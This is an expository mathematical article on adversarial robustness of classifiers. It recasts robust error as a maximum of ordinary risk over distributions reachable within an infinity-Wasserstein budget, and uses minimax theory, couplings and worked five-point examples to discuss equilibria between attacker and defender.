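# Adversarial robustness as distributional robustness: robust error as a maximum over distributions, and the equilibria this reveals

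## Robust error and the game between classifier and attacker

Adversarial robustness is the study of how well a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, performs when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe image changes that people cannot see but that made the best neural networks of the day misclassify the image. Attacks can also use physical objects or sound. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, list stickers that defeat stop-sign recognition, spectacles that defeat face recognition, and voice commands too high-pitched to hear.

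To measure the damage, researchers compare two averages. Let $P$ be the distribution of labelled examples $(x,y)$, $f$ a classifier, and $\ell(f(x),y)$ a loss, a number that says how bad the answer $f(x)$ is when the true label is $y$. The simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The ordinary risk of $f$ is its average loss:

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

For the robust risk, an attacker may first move each input by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$, the budget:

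$$R_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

For each example, the supremum ("sup") is the worst loss over all inputs within $\varepsilon$ of it, meaning the maximum, or the limit where no maximum exists. These worst losses are then averaged over examples. When the loss counts mistakes, the two quantities are the ordinary error and the robust error.

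Five points on a line are enough to show that the two can differ. Each point has probability 1/5, the attacker's budget is 1, and the classifier answers "plus" to the right of a threshold and "minus" everywhere else.

| Point | Label | Where the attacker can move it | Threshold at 0 | Threshold at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | minus | −4 to −2 | safe | safe |
| −2 | plus | −3 to −1 | wrong already | wrong already |
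| −0.5 | minus | −1.5 to 0.5 | attack succeeds | safe |
| 0.5 | plus | −0.5 to 1.5 | attack succeeds | wrong already |
| 2 | plus | 1 to 3 | safe | safe |
| **Ordinary error** | | | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| **Robust error** | | | 3/5 | 2/5 |

The threshold at 0 has lower ordinary error than the threshold at 0.75 but higher robust error. Moving the threshold to 0.75 means the defender always misclassifies the point at 0.5, but the attacker can no longer cause the point at −0.5 to be misclassified.

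By convention, the robust formula lets the attacker change $x$ to $x'$ but still compares the classifier's answer with $y$, the label of the original point. A third classifier, flexible enough to answer correctly at all five points, has zero ordinary error, which is also the Bayes error, the lowest error that any classifier can reach on these data. Its robust error is at least 4/5, because the attacker can swap −3 with −2 and −0.5 with 0.5, and each time the classifier gives the right answer for the new location, which is wrong for the original label. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, make the general point that under this convention even a Bayes-optimal classifier can have positive robust error, and that zero robust error is possible only if the two classes lie at least $2\varepsilon$ apart.

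Whether it makes sense to require the original label depends on the attacker's budget. If no person could see the change, a picture of a seven still shows a seven, and keeping the label seems right. With a large budget, the requirement becomes strange. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, and the classifier must then still answer "seven" for a grey image that began as a seven. Pydi and Jog mention other definitions but don't use them. One counts an error only if the answer is wrong for the point's new location, and another only if the answer changes. Most of the theory that follows keeps labels fixed, which matters there because the attacker can then never change how common each class is.

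### Adversarial training

Adversarial training runs the formula as a procedure to look for a classifier with low robust risk. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) still describes it as a prominent approach to robustness. In the version by Mądry and colleagues, each round has two steps.

Each round begins with an attack, during which the network's weights are held fixed. The program starts from a random point within $\varepsilon$ of each training input and moves it in several small steps in the direction that raises the loss. After each step, if the point is more than $\varepsilon$ from the input, the program moves it back within that distance. The program then replaces the training inputs with their attacked versions, keeps the labels, and adjusts the weights by an ordinary step of gradient descent. The next round's attack uses the new weights.

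Both steps need a useful gradient, and a count of mistakes doesn't provide one because it is flat at 0 or 1 and jumps between them. So in practice people train on a surrogate loss, a continuous substitute for the count. One example is cross-entropy, which grows as the network puts less probability on the true label. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls the surrogate approach fundamentally flawed, but every gradient-based method needs some substitute for the count.

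Danskin's theorem is the justification for expecting an update on attacked inputs to reduce the robust risk, even though the worst inputs shift as soon as the weights do. Roughly, for smooth functions, the slope of the loss at the worst input also gives a downhill direction for the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues concede that their networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, partly because the functions have kinks and partly because the attack finds only an approximately worst input, so they rely on experiments. When they restarted the attack 100,000 times around each of five test images, the final losses were close together, which suggests, but can't prove, that there was no much worse input nearby. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, their network classified 87.3% of untouched images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Those figures are out of date,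 but the procedure is still much the same. None of this guarantees that alternating between attacks and updates ever settles down, and for some very simple classifiers it does not.

### Order of play

*Machine vs Machine* (2017) modelled attack and update as moves in a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains, the other loses. The payoff is the expected loss. The defender picks a classifier to minimise it, and the attacker picks an attack to maximise it. *SoK* (2024), a survey of the field, stresses the order of moves, which the optimisation view tends to obscure.

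Matching pennies shows why the order of play matters. Two players each put down a coin. One player wins a penny from the other if the coins match and loses a penny if they differ. If either player has to show a coin before the other chooses, the other plays a best response, the optimal choice against a fixed choice of the opponent, and wins every time. Going first is therefore worth −1 and going second is worth +1 (Endriss, 2024, *Zero-Sum Games*).

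Going second never hurts in a zero-sum game. Write $\Phi(a,b)$ for the payoff when the minimising player chooses $a$ and the maximising player chooses $b$. For any particular pair $(a_0,b_0)$,

$$\min_a \Phi(a,b_0)\;\le\;\Phi(a_0,b_0)\;\le\;\max_b \Phi(a_0,b)$$

The left end does not depend on $a_0$ and the right end does not depend on $b_0$. So the inequality survives when $b_0$ makes the left end as large as possible and $a_0$ makes the right end as small as possible:

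$$\max_b\min_a \Phi(a,b)\;\le\;\min_a\max_b \Phi(a,b)$$

The maximising player commits first on the left side, and the minimising player commits first on the right. The difference between the two sides is the duality gap, which is 2 in matching pennies.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by deviating alone. Matching pennies has none if each player must pick a side, because the loser would rather turn the coin over. If a player tosses the coin instead, an opponent who must choose before the toss can't do better than break even on average, even knowing the odds. When both players toss, neither gains by stopping, so this is an equilibrium. The gap between the two orders of play is then zero, and their common outcome, the value of the game, is 0.

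The odds need not be even. Roth (2017), in *Zero Sum Games and the MinMax Theorem*, works through a game in which the maximising player picks a row and the minimising player picks a column, with payoffs of 3 and −1 in the first row and −2 and 1 in the second. Without randomness, the row player gets −1 by going first and 1 by going second. If the players can randomise, the row player can announce odds of 3/7 and 4/7 and get 1/7 on average whichever column the other player picks, while the column player can announce 2/7 and 5/7 and keep that average to at most 1/7. Each player can compute these odds from the payoffs, without guessing the other's plans.

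John von Neumann proved in 1928 that randomising always closes the gap when both players have finitely many options. His theorem does not cover the classification game, where the defender chooses among infinitely many classifiers and the attacker can move points anywhere within a ball. An equilibrium in this game is pure if the classifier is deterministic and mixed if the classifier is randomised, meaning that it draws its answer, or the model that gives it, at random after the attacker has moved. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) found the matching-pennies problem in their version of the game, where no equilibrium exists if both sides are deterministic.

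A zero gap also does not guarantee an equilibrium, because both players must have a choice that attains their optimum (*Minimax theorems*, University of Michigan course notes). There may be no best classifier, even when classifiers can get arbitrarily close to the best value. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) uses approximate equilibria in that case.

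### What an equilibrium would give a defender

In the five-point example, suppose the attacker commits first and moves −3 and −2 to −2.5, moves −0.5 and 0.5 to 0, and leaves 2 alone, all within the budget. The points −2.5 and 0 then each hold one plus and one minus of equal weight, so any classifier, randomized or not, loses 1/5 at each. This single attack therefore forces an error of at least 2/5 on every classifier. The threshold at 0.75 never has an error above 2/5 under any attack. Since the two bounds are equal, the attack and this threshold form a pure equilibrium with value 2/5.

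A defender who trains a network and measures a robust error of 40% usually can't tell whether the method is bad or the problem is hard, so a bigger network or more tuning might help. For these five points, the attacked data certify that neither would. Etessami (2026) states in *2-Player Zero-Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem* that in finite games, each player's equilibrium strategy secures the value for that player, whatever the opponent does. Even without an equilibrium, any attack fixed in advance gives a lower bound on the robust error, though the bound may not be tight.

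The certificate covers only the classifiers the defender was allowed to choose from. In the five-point example, the defender could choose any classifier. If the defender is limited to networks of one architecture, the value of the game can be higher, and Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall as they enlarged their networks.

The game's other product is an attack that works without access to the target classifier. *Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) builds on this to train such an attack. The attacker knows what kind of classifier the target is but can't inspect or query it, so it trains an attack generator against a stand-in classifier that keeps learning to resist. At equilibrium, the generator's output gives every classifier in the class a loss of at least the value of the game. On the five points, the fixed attack gives the threshold at 0 an error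 of 2/5. An attacker who could see that classifier would get 3/5, but the fixed attack guarantees at least 2/5 against every classifier in the class.

Bose and colleagues' proof that the order of play makes no difference requires a convex loss, a convex class of classifiers (any mixture of two members is also a member) and an attacker who can use any measurable rule for moving points. They acknowledge that neural networks of a fixed architecture don't form a convex class. Their experiments used such networks anyway, and their attacks beat earlier blind attacks by an average of 29.9% in relative terms against undefended models and 47.2% against robust ones. These results are decent evidence that the idea is useful, but they don't show that the training reached an equilibrium.

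### An attacker without a strategy

The formula for robust risk does not allow the attacker to go first. Its supremum is inside the expectation, so $x'$ is chosen separately for each example, after both the example and the classifier are fixed. If $f$ changes, every $x'$ may change. The formula therefore describes how the attacker reacts to a classifier, and a reaction cannot be held fixed while the defender looks for the best reply. The minimum of $R_\varepsilon(f)$ over classifiers gives the right-hand side of the minimax inequality, but the formula does not provide the left-hand side, which the duality gap, the equilibrium and the certificate all require.

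The attack on the five points got around this because it was a new data set, with two points at −2.5, two at 0 and one at 2, which we can write down before any classifier exists. To do the same in general, we let the attacker choose a whole distribution $Q$ from the reachable set $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)$, which contains every distribution obtainable from $P$ by moves within the budget. We then need to show that the largest ordinary risk over that set equals the robust risk.

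## Rewriting robust error as a maximum over distributions

An attack on a whole data set is a plan for moving probability from some places to others. Optimal transport, the branch of mathematics that studies such plans, describes each one by a coupling. A coupling of $P$ and $Q$ is a joint distribution $\gamma$ over pairs of an original example $(x,y)$ and its attacked version $(x',y')$. The original examples have distribution $P$ and the attacked versions have distribution $Q$. These distributions are the marginals of $\gamma$.

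The attack on the five points is a coupling with five pairs, each of probability 1/5. It pairs the minus at −3 with a minus at −2.5, the plus at −2 with a plus at −2.5, and so on. The first points of the pairs make up the original data set, and the second points make up the attacked one.

Meunier and colleagues define the reachable set through such couplings. A distribution $Q$ belongs to $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)$ if there is a coupling $\gamma$ that meets four conditions:

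1. its first marginal is $P$;
2. its second marginal is $Q$;
3. $d(x,x')\le\varepsilon$ almost surely;
4. $y=y'$ almost surely.

"Almost surely" means with probability 1 under $\gamma$, so exceptions may exist if their total probability is zero. $Q$ is reachable if at least one plan that produces it meets the condition. For example, suppose two minus points of equal weight trade places over a distance far beyond the budget. The resulting $Q$ equals $P$, which is reachable because leaving both points in place also produces it.

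A plan may also split the mass at a single point, for instance by sending half of the minus at −0.5 to −1 and the other half to 0. In that case the attacker tosses a coin each time this example comes up. If $P$ is a data set of $N$ equally likely examples $(x_i,y_i)$, the reachable distributions are exactly the averages

$$Q=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N Q_i$$

where $Q_i$ is any distribution over inputs within $\varepsilon$ of $x_i$, all with the label $y_i$. The attacker can use a single point for $Q_i$, or spread it over the whole ball.

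### One ball for each class

The same set can be described by a distance between distributions. For two distributions of inputs $\mu$ and $\nu$, the infinity-Wasserstein distance is

$$W_\infty(\mu,\nu)=\inf_{\gamma\in\Pi(\mu,\nu)}\;\operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{(x,x')\sim\gamma}\,d(x,x')$$

where $\Pi(\mu,\nu)$ is the set of all couplings of the two. The essential supremum is the longest move in a plan, ignoring moves of total probability zero, and the infimum looks for the plan whose longest move is shortest. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, points to an earlier theorem that some coupling always attains this infimum. So a distance of at most $\varepsilon$ means that an actual plan keeps every move within $\varepsilon$, apart from a set of probability zero. Without that theorem, we would know only that there are plans with moves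 as close to $\varepsilon$ as we like.

This distance says nothing about labels, so we apply it to each class separately. Let $P_y$ be the part of $P$ with label $y$. Its total mass is the frequency of that class. By the fourth condition, $\gamma$ puts no mass on pairs with different labels, so it breaks up into one coupling of $P_y$ and $Q_y$ for each class. In the other direction, if we have a coupling within the budget for each class, their sum meets all four conditions. Writing $Q$ as the list of its class parts, we get

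$$\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)=\prod_{y}\big\{Q_y:\;W_\infty(P_y,Q_y)\le\varepsilon\big\}$$

The product means that the attacker's choice in one class doesn't restrict the choice in another. A coupling exists only between measures of equal total mass, so each $Q_y$ has the same mass as $P_y$ and the class frequencies stay fixed. Pydi and Jog describe the attacker by such balls, with each class rescaled to total mass 1. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) leaves the masses as they are. The rescaling makes no difference, because multiplying both measures by the same number doesn't change how far any mass has to move.

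A single ball around the pooled inputs would be wrong because it would include data the attacker can't produce. Suppose a minus at 0 and a plus at 1 have equal weight, and the budget is 0.5. Swapping the labels leaves the pooled inputs unchanged, so the swapped data would be in the ball. But to get the same data without changing labels, the attacker would have to move each point by 1, which exceeds the budget.

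### A cost that is either zero or infinite

Optimal transport usually puts a price on each move and looks for the cheapest plan. The price that fits this attacker is

$$c_\varepsilon\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } d(x,x')\le\varepsilon \text{ and } y=y'\\ \infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A plan's expected cost is infinite if it puts any positive probability on forbidden moves, and zero otherwise. The minimum cost of moving $P$ to $Q$ is therefore zero if $Q$ is reachable and infinite if it is not. Because the budget is already part of the cost, a transport ball, meaning all $Q$ whose minimum cost is at most $\eta$, is the same set $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)$ for every finite $\eta\ge0$. This is the first half of Proposition 1 in the paper by Meunier and colleagues. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, makes the same observation about infinity-Wasserstein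 balls, namely that a ball of radius $r$ is a transport ball of radius 0.

Describing the attacker this way connects the problem to distributionally robust optimisation, the field the survey covers. That field already studies the worst expected loss over a set of distributions near the data, and transport balls are among its standard sets. Earlier work in the field had treated adversarial examples with balls that limit how far points move on average, which gives a different attacker. Meunier and colleagues also couldn't rely on the field's general duality theorem, because it didn't cover infinite costs. They thought its proof might extend to that case but wrote a separate one.

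Because the cost jumps from zero to infinity, a tiny change in the data can cause a large change in the lowest possible robust error. Suppose a minus is at 0 and a plus is at 2, each with probability 1/2, and the budget is 1. The attacker can move both to 1, where no classifier can have an error below 1/2. If the plus starts at 2.001 instead, the two reachable intervals don't touch, and the lowest possible robust error drops to 0. Kim and Kwon show the same kind of jump in robust error with three classes, and for this reason they do their statistics with smoother costs that grow with distance.

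### Testing whether a distribution is reachable

To show that $Q$ is reachable, it is enough to write down a coupling. To show that it isn't, we would have to rule out every coupling, and there is a test for this that only looks at sets. Take a single class and scale its mass to 1. For a set $S$ of inputs, let $S^\varepsilon$ be the set of inputs at distance at most $\varepsilon$ from $S$. Whatever mass $P$ has in $S$ must end up in $S^\varepsilon$, so a reachable $Q$ satisfies

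$$P(S)\le Q(S^\varepsilon)\quad\text{for every measurable set } S$$

The converse also holds. If no set violates the inequality, some coupling stays within the budget. Pydi and Jog state this as a second formula for the infinity-Wasserstein distance, which makes it the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which every set satisfies the inequality. They also quote Volker Strassen's 1965 theorem that the largest shortfall $P(S)-Q(S^\varepsilon)$ over all sets $S$ equals the least mass that a coupling can move further than $\varepsilon$. If the largest shortfall is zero, some coupling moves no mass further than $\varepsilon$.

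For example, let the class have half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and suppose the attacker wants to spread that mass evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. We only need to check the sets $\{0\}$, $\{1\}$ and $\{0, 1\}$, because adding other points to $S$ doesn't change $P(S)$ and can't make $S^\varepsilon$ smaller.

| Set $S$ | $P(S)$ | $Q(S^\varepsilon)$ with budget 0.5 | $Q(S^\varepsilon)$ with budget 0.4 |
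|---|---|---|---|
| 0 alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| both points | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

With a budget of 0.5 every set passes, and one suitable plan spreads the mass at 0 evenly over the left half of the interval and the mass at 1 evenly over the right half. The test fails if the budget is 0.4. The largest shortfall is then 0.2, so every plan has to move at least a fifth of the mass farther than 0.4. That fifth is the mass that the even spread has between 0.4 and 0.6, where every point is more than 0.4 from both ends.

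The infinity-Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is thus 0.5, although the average move in the plan is 0.25. An attacker with an average budget of 0.25 could therefore produce the even spread. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) also distinguishes between average and worst displacement.

### Proof of the identity

Fix a classifier $f$. Let $g(x,y)=\ell(f(x),y)$ be its loss at an example, and let

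$$g_\varepsilon(x,y)=\sup_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon} g(x',y)$$

be the worst loss within the budget. The robust risk $R_\varepsilon(f)$ is the average of $g_\varepsilon$ under $P$, and the claim is that

$$R_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[g_\varepsilon(x,y)\big]=\max_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[g(x,y)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the largest ordinary risk that $f$ can have on a reachable distribution.

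This is almost immediate for a finite data set. A reachable $Q$ is an average of distributions $Q_i$, one for each example, and the expected loss is an average of $N$ terms, of which the $i$-th depends only on $Q_i$. The attacker can therefore maximise each term separately by putting all of $Q_i$'s mass on a worst input near $x_i$. A general $P$ may have infinitely many possible inputs, so it needs a fuller proof, and the one below follows Proposition 2 of Meunier and colleagues.

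We show first that no reachable distribution gives more than the robust risk. Take any $Q$ in the set, with its coupling $\gamma$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[g(x',y')\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\big[g(x',y')\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\big[g_\varepsilon(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[g_\varepsilon(x,y)\big]$$

The first equality holds because the second marginal of $\gamma$ is $Q$. The inequality holds because $x'$ is almost surely within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ and has the same label, so the supremum in $g_\varepsilon(x,y)$ is over a set that contains $x'$. The last equality holds because the first marginal is $P$.

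Now we need a reachable distribution that gives as much as the robust risk. For each example $(x,y)$, choose a worst input within the budget and call it $T(x,y)$. Draw an example from $P$, replace $x$ by $T(x,y)$, keep the label, and let $Q_T$ be the distribution of the result. The pairs of original and moved examples form a coupling that meets all four conditions, so $Q_T$ is reachable, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_T}\big[g(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[g(T(x,y),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[g_\varepsilon(x,y)\big]$$

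The step "choose a worst input" needs care because there may be several worst inputs for each of infinitely many examples. If we pick among them erratically enough, the moved examples have no well-defined distribution and $Q_T$ doesn't exist. The choice must be measurable, meaning that a moved example has a well-defined probability of landing in any reasonable set. Meunier and colleagues use a selection theorem to show that such a choice exists under two assumptions. Closed balls must be compact, as they are in ordinary finite-dimensional space, and the loss must be upper semi-continuous, so that its value at an input is never below the limit of its values at inputs approaching it. Pydi and Jog had earlier proposed an attacker who moves each point at random but, because of measurability problems, had left open how that attacker relates to the usual robust risk.

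Upper semi-continuity also ensures that a worst input exists. Without it, the loss might equal $x$ for inputs below 1 and 0 for all others. An attacker with a budget of 1 can then move a point from 0 to 0.99 or 0.999 and bring its loss as close to 1 as desired, but no input has a loss of exactly 1. Pydi and Jog handle such cases by choosing an input whose loss is within $\delta$ of the supremum and then letting $\delta$ shrink to zero. The identity still holds with a supremum in place of the maximum. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that version for every Borel-measurable loss on finite-dimensional space, which covers practically any function someone could write down.

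When the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, a worst input always exists. The supremum of a collection of zeros and ones is in the collection, so if the worst loss is 1, some input within the budget causes a mistake.

In the five-point example, one attack moves the minus at −0.5 to 0.5 and the plus at 0.5 to −0.5, and leaves the other three points where they are. On the resulting data set, the ordinary error of the threshold at 0 equals its robust error on the original data. The earlier fixed attack also produces a data set in the reachable set, but this threshold makes fewer mistakes on it. Which data set in the reachable set is worst depends on the classifier.

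The first half of the proof also shows which attacks are optimal. Under $\gamma$, the difference $g_\varepsilon(x,y)-g(x',y')$ is nonnegative with probability one, so if its average is zero, it is zero with probability one. So for a bounded loss, $Q$ is a best response to the classifier exactly when some plan for it sends examples to worst inputs with probability one. If an example has two equally bad inputs within range, the attacker may use either or divide the mass between them in any proportion.

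The result also holds for a randomised classifier, provided the attacker chooses the perturbation before the model is drawn. The same proof works if $g(x,y)$ is the average loss over the draw. Meunier and colleagues state the result in this more general form, which includes a deterministic classifier as the special case where one model has probability 1.

Frank and Niles-Weed prove a converse, that adding any other distribution $Q$ to the reachable set would break the identity for some loss. If $W_\infty(P_y,Q_y)$ is greater than $\varepsilon$ for some class $y$, there is a bounded continuous function whose average under $Q_y$ is higher than the average under $P_y$ of its largest value within $\varepsilon$ of each point. With that function as the loss on class $y$ and zero loss on the other classes, the expected loss under $Q$ exceeds the robust risk. If $Q$ changes the class frequencies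 instead, a loss of 1 on a class that is more common under $Q$, and zero on the others, has the same effect.

### A linear payoff on a convex, compact set

In the original formula, the attacker searches the ball around each example for a high loss. For a neural network, the loss over that ball may have many separate peaks. In the new formula, the attacker chooses $Q$, and the payoff is an average under $Q$. An average is linear in the distribution. If $Q$ is a mixture of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, then

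$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[g]=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{Q_1}[g]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{Q_2}[g]$$

however irregular $g$ may be. This doesn't make an attack any easier to compute. The peaks are still there, and Meunier and colleagues note that finding the exact worst loss is usually NP-hard, which makes an efficient general method unlikely. The gain is in what we can prove about the game.

The reachable set is also convex, so any mixture of two reachable distributions is reachable. Suppose $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are couplings for $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and we mix them with the same weights as the distributions. The first marginal is still $P$, because both couplings have first marginal $P$, and the second is the mixture of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$. Neither coupling puts any probability on moves that are too long or that change a label, so their mixture doesn't either. An attacker with two attacks can produce the mixture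 by tossing a weighted coin for each example to decide which attack to use.

The third property is weak compactness. A sequence $Q_n$ converges weakly to $Q$ if the average of every bounded continuous function under $Q_n$ converges to its average under $Q$. A set is weakly compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges weakly to a member of the set. The second half of Proposition 1 is that $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)$ is convex and weakly compact. The proof of compactness has two parts.

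The first part shows that mass can't escape to infinity. For any small $\delta$, there is a compact set $K$ that holds at least $1-\delta$ of the mass of $P$. Widening $K$ by $\varepsilon$ without changing labels gives another compact set, because closed balls are compact. Every reachable $Q$ puts at least $1-\delta$ of its mass in this wider set, since mass that starts in $K$ moves at most $\varepsilon$. By Prokhorov's theorem, every sequence of reachable distributions then has a weakly convergent subsequence.

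We still have to show that the limit is reachable. Suppose $Q_n$ converges to $Q$, and let $\gamma_n$ be a coupling for $Q_n$. The couplings can't lose mass to infinity either, so a subsequence converges to some $\gamma$, whose marginals are $P$ and $Q$. The set of pairs with $d(x,x')\le\varepsilon$ and $y=y'$ is closed and contains all the mass of every $\gamma_n$, so it also contains all the mass of $\gamma$. So $\gamma$ meets the four conditions.

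Both parts can fail if we change the set-up. If moves had to be strictly shorter than $\varepsilon$, an attacker with a budget of 1 could move a point from 0 to 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, but not to the limit, 1. Balls are compact in the space of images with finitely many pixels, but not in infinite-dimensional spaces. There, an attacker could move a point at the origin by one unit along the first axis, the second, the third and so on, and no subsequence of these attacks would converge.

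Compactness ensures that an optimal attack exists. If the loss is bounded and upper semi-continuous, the expected loss is an upper semi-continuous function of $Q$, so it attains its maximum on a compact set. An optimal attack also exists when the attacker must commit to $Q$ before the defender chooses a classifier. The attacker then maximises the infimum of the expected loss over all classifiers, which is upper semi-continuous because it is an infimum of upper semi-continuous functions. An optimal classifier is not guaranteed to exist, because the set of classifiers need not be compact.

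Even when the loss only counts mistakes, upper semi-continuity depends on how ties are treated. Suppose a classifier answers "minus" at exactly 0 and "plus" to the right of it. A point whose true label is minus is misclassified at 1/10, 1/100, 1/1000 and so on, but not at their limit, 0. The error therefore drops in the limit, and upper semi-continuity fails. Meunier and colleagues avoid this by giving the classifier a continuous score, positive for "plus" and negative for "minus", and counting a score of exactly zero as a mistake for both labels. The inputs that cause a mistake then form a closed set.

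Convexity, compactness and a linear payoff are also the conditions a minimax theorem requires on the attacker's side. Two later papers on when surrogate losses are safe to use, *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) and *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025), likewise let the attacker maximise over infinity-Wasserstein balls when they swap the minimum and maximum.

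### Attackers who cannot split a point

If we describe an attack as a map that sends each example to one new place, the distributions that attacks can produce don't form a convex set. This description may seem simpler, and it fits both the program in adversarial training and the best response $T$ in the proof.

The simplest example is a class with all its mass at 0 and a budget of 1. A map can send this mass to any single point from −1 to 1, but it can't produce the even mixture of −1 and 1 because it can't split the mass. With couplings allowed, the reachable set contains every distribution on the interval from −1 to 1, including that mixture.

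Convexity can fail even when no single point carries positive mass. For example, the mass may be spread evenly along a vertical line segment in the plane, again with a budget of 1. One map shifts the segment one unit to the left, and another shifts it one unit to the right. To produce the even mixture of the two results, the attacker must send half the mass at each height to the left and half to the right, because moving a full unit sideways uses up the budget and leaves nothing for a change of height. No map can do this. However, a map can cut the segment into thin stripes and shift them alternately left and right, and as the stripes get thinner, the result converges weakly to the mixture. The set of distributions that maps can produce is therefore not closed in this case, so compactness fails along with convexity.

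Against a fixed classifier, the attacker can do as well with a deterministic map as with a randomised attack. Suppose the class at 0 gives a loss of $a$ if it moves to −1 and $b$ if it moves to +1. Splitting it between the two gives a weighted average of $a$ and $b$, which is at most the larger of the two. Meunier and colleagues remark that a deterministic best response exists against every classifier, including randomised ones. This is why randomising the attack doesn't change the robust risk, and why adversarial training can work with one attacked version of each input.

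They can make a difference once the attacker has to commit first. Suppose the defender has only two classifiers, one that is wrong about this class only at −1 and another that is wrong only at +1. If the attacker announces a move to −1, the defender picks the second classifier and the attacker gets nothing. A move to +1 fails in the same way, and a move to any other single location fails because neither classifier is wrong there. If the attacker announces an even split between −1 and +1, both classifiers are wrong half the time, so the attacker gets 1/2 whichever one the defender picks.

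## When the different definitions of the attacker agree

Maps and couplings are two of the four ways in which researchers describe the attacker. Fix a classifier $f$ and write $g(x,y)$ for its loss, as before. The four descriptions give four risks:

$$\begin{aligned}
R_\varepsilon(f)&=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon} g(x',y)\Big] &&\text{(pointwise supremum)}\\
R^{\text{map}}_\varepsilon(f)&=\sup_{T}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[g(T(x,y),y)\big] &&\text{(measurable map)}\\
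R^{\text{ker}}_\varepsilon(f)&=\sup_{\kappa}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\kappa(x,y)}\big[g(x',y)\big] &&\text{(random kernel)}\\
R^{\text{dist}}_\varepsilon(f)&=\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[g(x,y)\big] &&\text{(distribution)}
\end{aligned}$$

The pointwise supremum is the original formula, which Mądry and colleagues minimise in training. Pinot and colleagues let the attacker choose a measurable map $T$ that sends each example to one input within the budget. Pydi and Jog let the attacker randomise, using a kernel $\kappa$ that gives each example a probability distribution over the inputs within the budget. Meunier and colleagues let the attacker choose $Q$ directly from the reachable set, which uses an infinity-Wasserstein ball for each class.

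In the five-point example with the threshold at 0, a budget of 1 lets the attacker move the minus at −0.5 anywhere from −1.5 to 0.5. The supremum of the loss over that interval is 1. A map can send the point to 0.5, a kernel can scatter it evenly between 0 and 0.5, and a distribution can put a fifth of its mass at 0.5 with the label minus. Each of these attacks makes the classifier wrong on this example with probability 1.

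A map is a kernel that puts all its probability on one input, and applying a kernel to $P$ produces a reachable distribution. So, as Pydi and Jog note,

$$R^{\text{map}}_\varepsilon(f)\;\le\;R^{\text{ker}}_\varepsilon(f)\;\le\;R^{\text{dist}}_\varepsilon(f)$$

For a Borel loss on ordinary finite-dimensional space, the kernel risk and the distributional risk are equal, because every coupling has a conditional distribution of the attacked input given the original example, which is a kernel. By the proof of the identity, no reachable distribution gives a higher risk than the pointwise risk. All four risks therefore agree if maps alone can come arbitrarily close to $R_\varepsilon(f)$. This assumes that $R_\varepsilon(f)$ is defined, which is not true for some classifiers.

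### A region whose expansion has no probability

With two classes and a loss that counts mistakes, we can describe a classifier by the region $A$ in which it answers "plus". The attacker beats it on a minus example by reaching $A$, and on a plus example by reaching the complement $A^c$. Let $A^{\oplus\varepsilon}$, the Minkowski expansion of $A$, be the union of the closed balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around all points of $A$. If $P_-$ and $P_+$ are the two class parts of $P$, the robust error is

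$$R_\varepsilon(A)=P_-\big(A^{\oplus\varepsilon}\big)+P_+\big((A^c)^{\oplus\varepsilon}\big)$$

$P$ assigns probabilities to Borel sets, the sets we can build from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. The expansion of $A$ is a union of balls, one for each point of $A$. Since $A$ usually has uncountably many points, its expansion might not be Borel even if $A$ is. On a line, the expansion is always Borel because it consists of separate intervals, each at least $2\varepsilon$ long, and a line has room for only countably many of those.

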